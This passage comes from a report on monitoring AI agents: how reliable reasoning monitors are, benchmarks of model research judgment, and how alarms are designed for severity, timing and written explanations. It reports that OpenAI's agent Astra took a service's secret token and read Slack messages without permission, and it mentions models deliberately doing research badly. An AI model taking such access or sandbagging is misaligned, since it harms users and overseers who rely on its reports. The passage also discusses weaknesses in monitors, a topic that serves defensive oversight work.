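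An operator therefore shouldn't depend on reasoning alone, but it is hard to say how much else is needed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that nobody yet knows what level of monitorability would ensure safety in a given domain. A drop in a benchmark score is a reason for concern, but an operator can't tell from it when to stop trusting a monitor.

### Reviewing work that is hard to check

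Most of these tests have an answer a grader can verify, such as whether a model broke into a system. A monitor of AI research may instead have to judge whether an experiment is worth running or whether a plan has a subtle flaw. Experts often disagree about such questions, and the result may not be known for months.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge research proposals by asking them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model matched the experts' labels in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

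With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%. The best model in August was at the upper end of that range, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. It is more likely that none of the models is much better than chance at this task, so the November results don't show that newer models are worse judges.

People match the labels only 77% of the time, so some of the labels probably reflect one expert's preferences more than the quality of the proposals. This limits how much a perfect score would mean. Still, a group of people can do better than one person. If three reviewers each have a 77% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 87% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority is right only about 65% of the time. Three copies of the same language model would gain even less,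 because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Comparing results instead of opinions gives firmer evidence but takes much more work. *TasteVal* (2026), another benchmark of research judgment, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant. The best human attempt serves as the expert baseline. This may be practical for a benchmark, but an operator can't repeat it for every piece of research an AI agent produces.

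A model that can't reliably tell good research from bad is unlikely to notice when another model does a research task badly on purpose. Until models get better at this, a research monitor would probably be most useful for checking things it can verify, such as whether reported results match the log files, and experts would still have to judge the rest.

### What an alarm must contain

A probe's score alone can be enough for a reviewer to check a short exchange, but for a long session the reviewer also needs to know where to look. Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.93 to an agent's session of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need ten hours to read it. A 300-word chat with the same score would take little more than a minute.

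A probe that scores every token can show where the score rose. That location is always a real position in the record, unlike a generator's quotation, which may be made up. But the location doesn't explain what is wrong. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. To tell whether this step was allowed, a reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for and that the conversation contained no explicit permission to take the token. A score can't convey all of this, but OpenAI's description does in a few sentences.

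The alarm also needs a severity rating so that reviewers know what to read first. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and had its monitor rate Astra's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 responses a severity of 3 or higher, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. It gave 13.62% of tasks, or about 7,400, a severity of 1 or 2. If each review took five minutes, reviewers would need less than three hours for the serious cases and more than 600 hours for the minor ones.

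Severity ratings can be wrong too, and a serious case rated 2 would be lost among thousands of minor ones. OpenAI's internal system pages the security team only for alarms with the highest priority, so a serious alarm given too low a priority could arrive too late. Ratings can also be too high. The monitor has assigned a severity of 4, for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, only in false alarms and artificial tests. If reviewers get used to dismissing such alarms, they may dismiss a real one.

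OpenAI's monitor for Astra runs alongside the agent, and the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The reviewer needs to know whether the action has already happened, whether the agent is still running, and whether anyone can undo the damage. If the agent is about to delete a database, an automatic pause followed by a review is better than a detailed report ten minutes later.

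In some products, OpenAI lets users see an explanation and the agent's actions, then decide whether to resume. Users know better than a security team what they meant to allow, but they may be impatient to finish the task or may have asked for something harmful. Business customers can send the alerts to their own security teams instead. When requests arrive through OpenAI's developer interface without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the requests into a full session or pause it automatically, so the person who receives the alert has to reconstruct the rest of the session.

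A written report saves reviewers a lot of time even if it is sometimes wrong. If checking a report against the parts of the log it cites takes ten minutes, a reviewer can handle 48 alarms in an eight-hour day, but couldn't finish reading even one of the long sessions in that time. If one report in ten is misleading and the reviewer fails to notice half of those, two or three of the day's decisions will be based on misleading reports. That is usually better than leaving 47 alarms unread, though perhaps not if each decision leads to suspending a customer's account.

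The operator can reduce this risk by requiring a step number for every action the report describes. Software can then check that each action occurred, much as it can check a quotation. A claim that something is absent, such as "the user never gave permission", is much harder to check because one overlooked message anywhere in the conversation can make it false. The reviewer should look for such a message before acting on the alarm.

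A separate classifier can decide whether to raise the alarm, so that a fabricated report can't trigger one. Some alarms will come without any explanation. OpenAI says it can't always provide detailed explanations because it has committed not to retain certain customers' data. Those customers need to keep their own logs to find out why an agent stopped.
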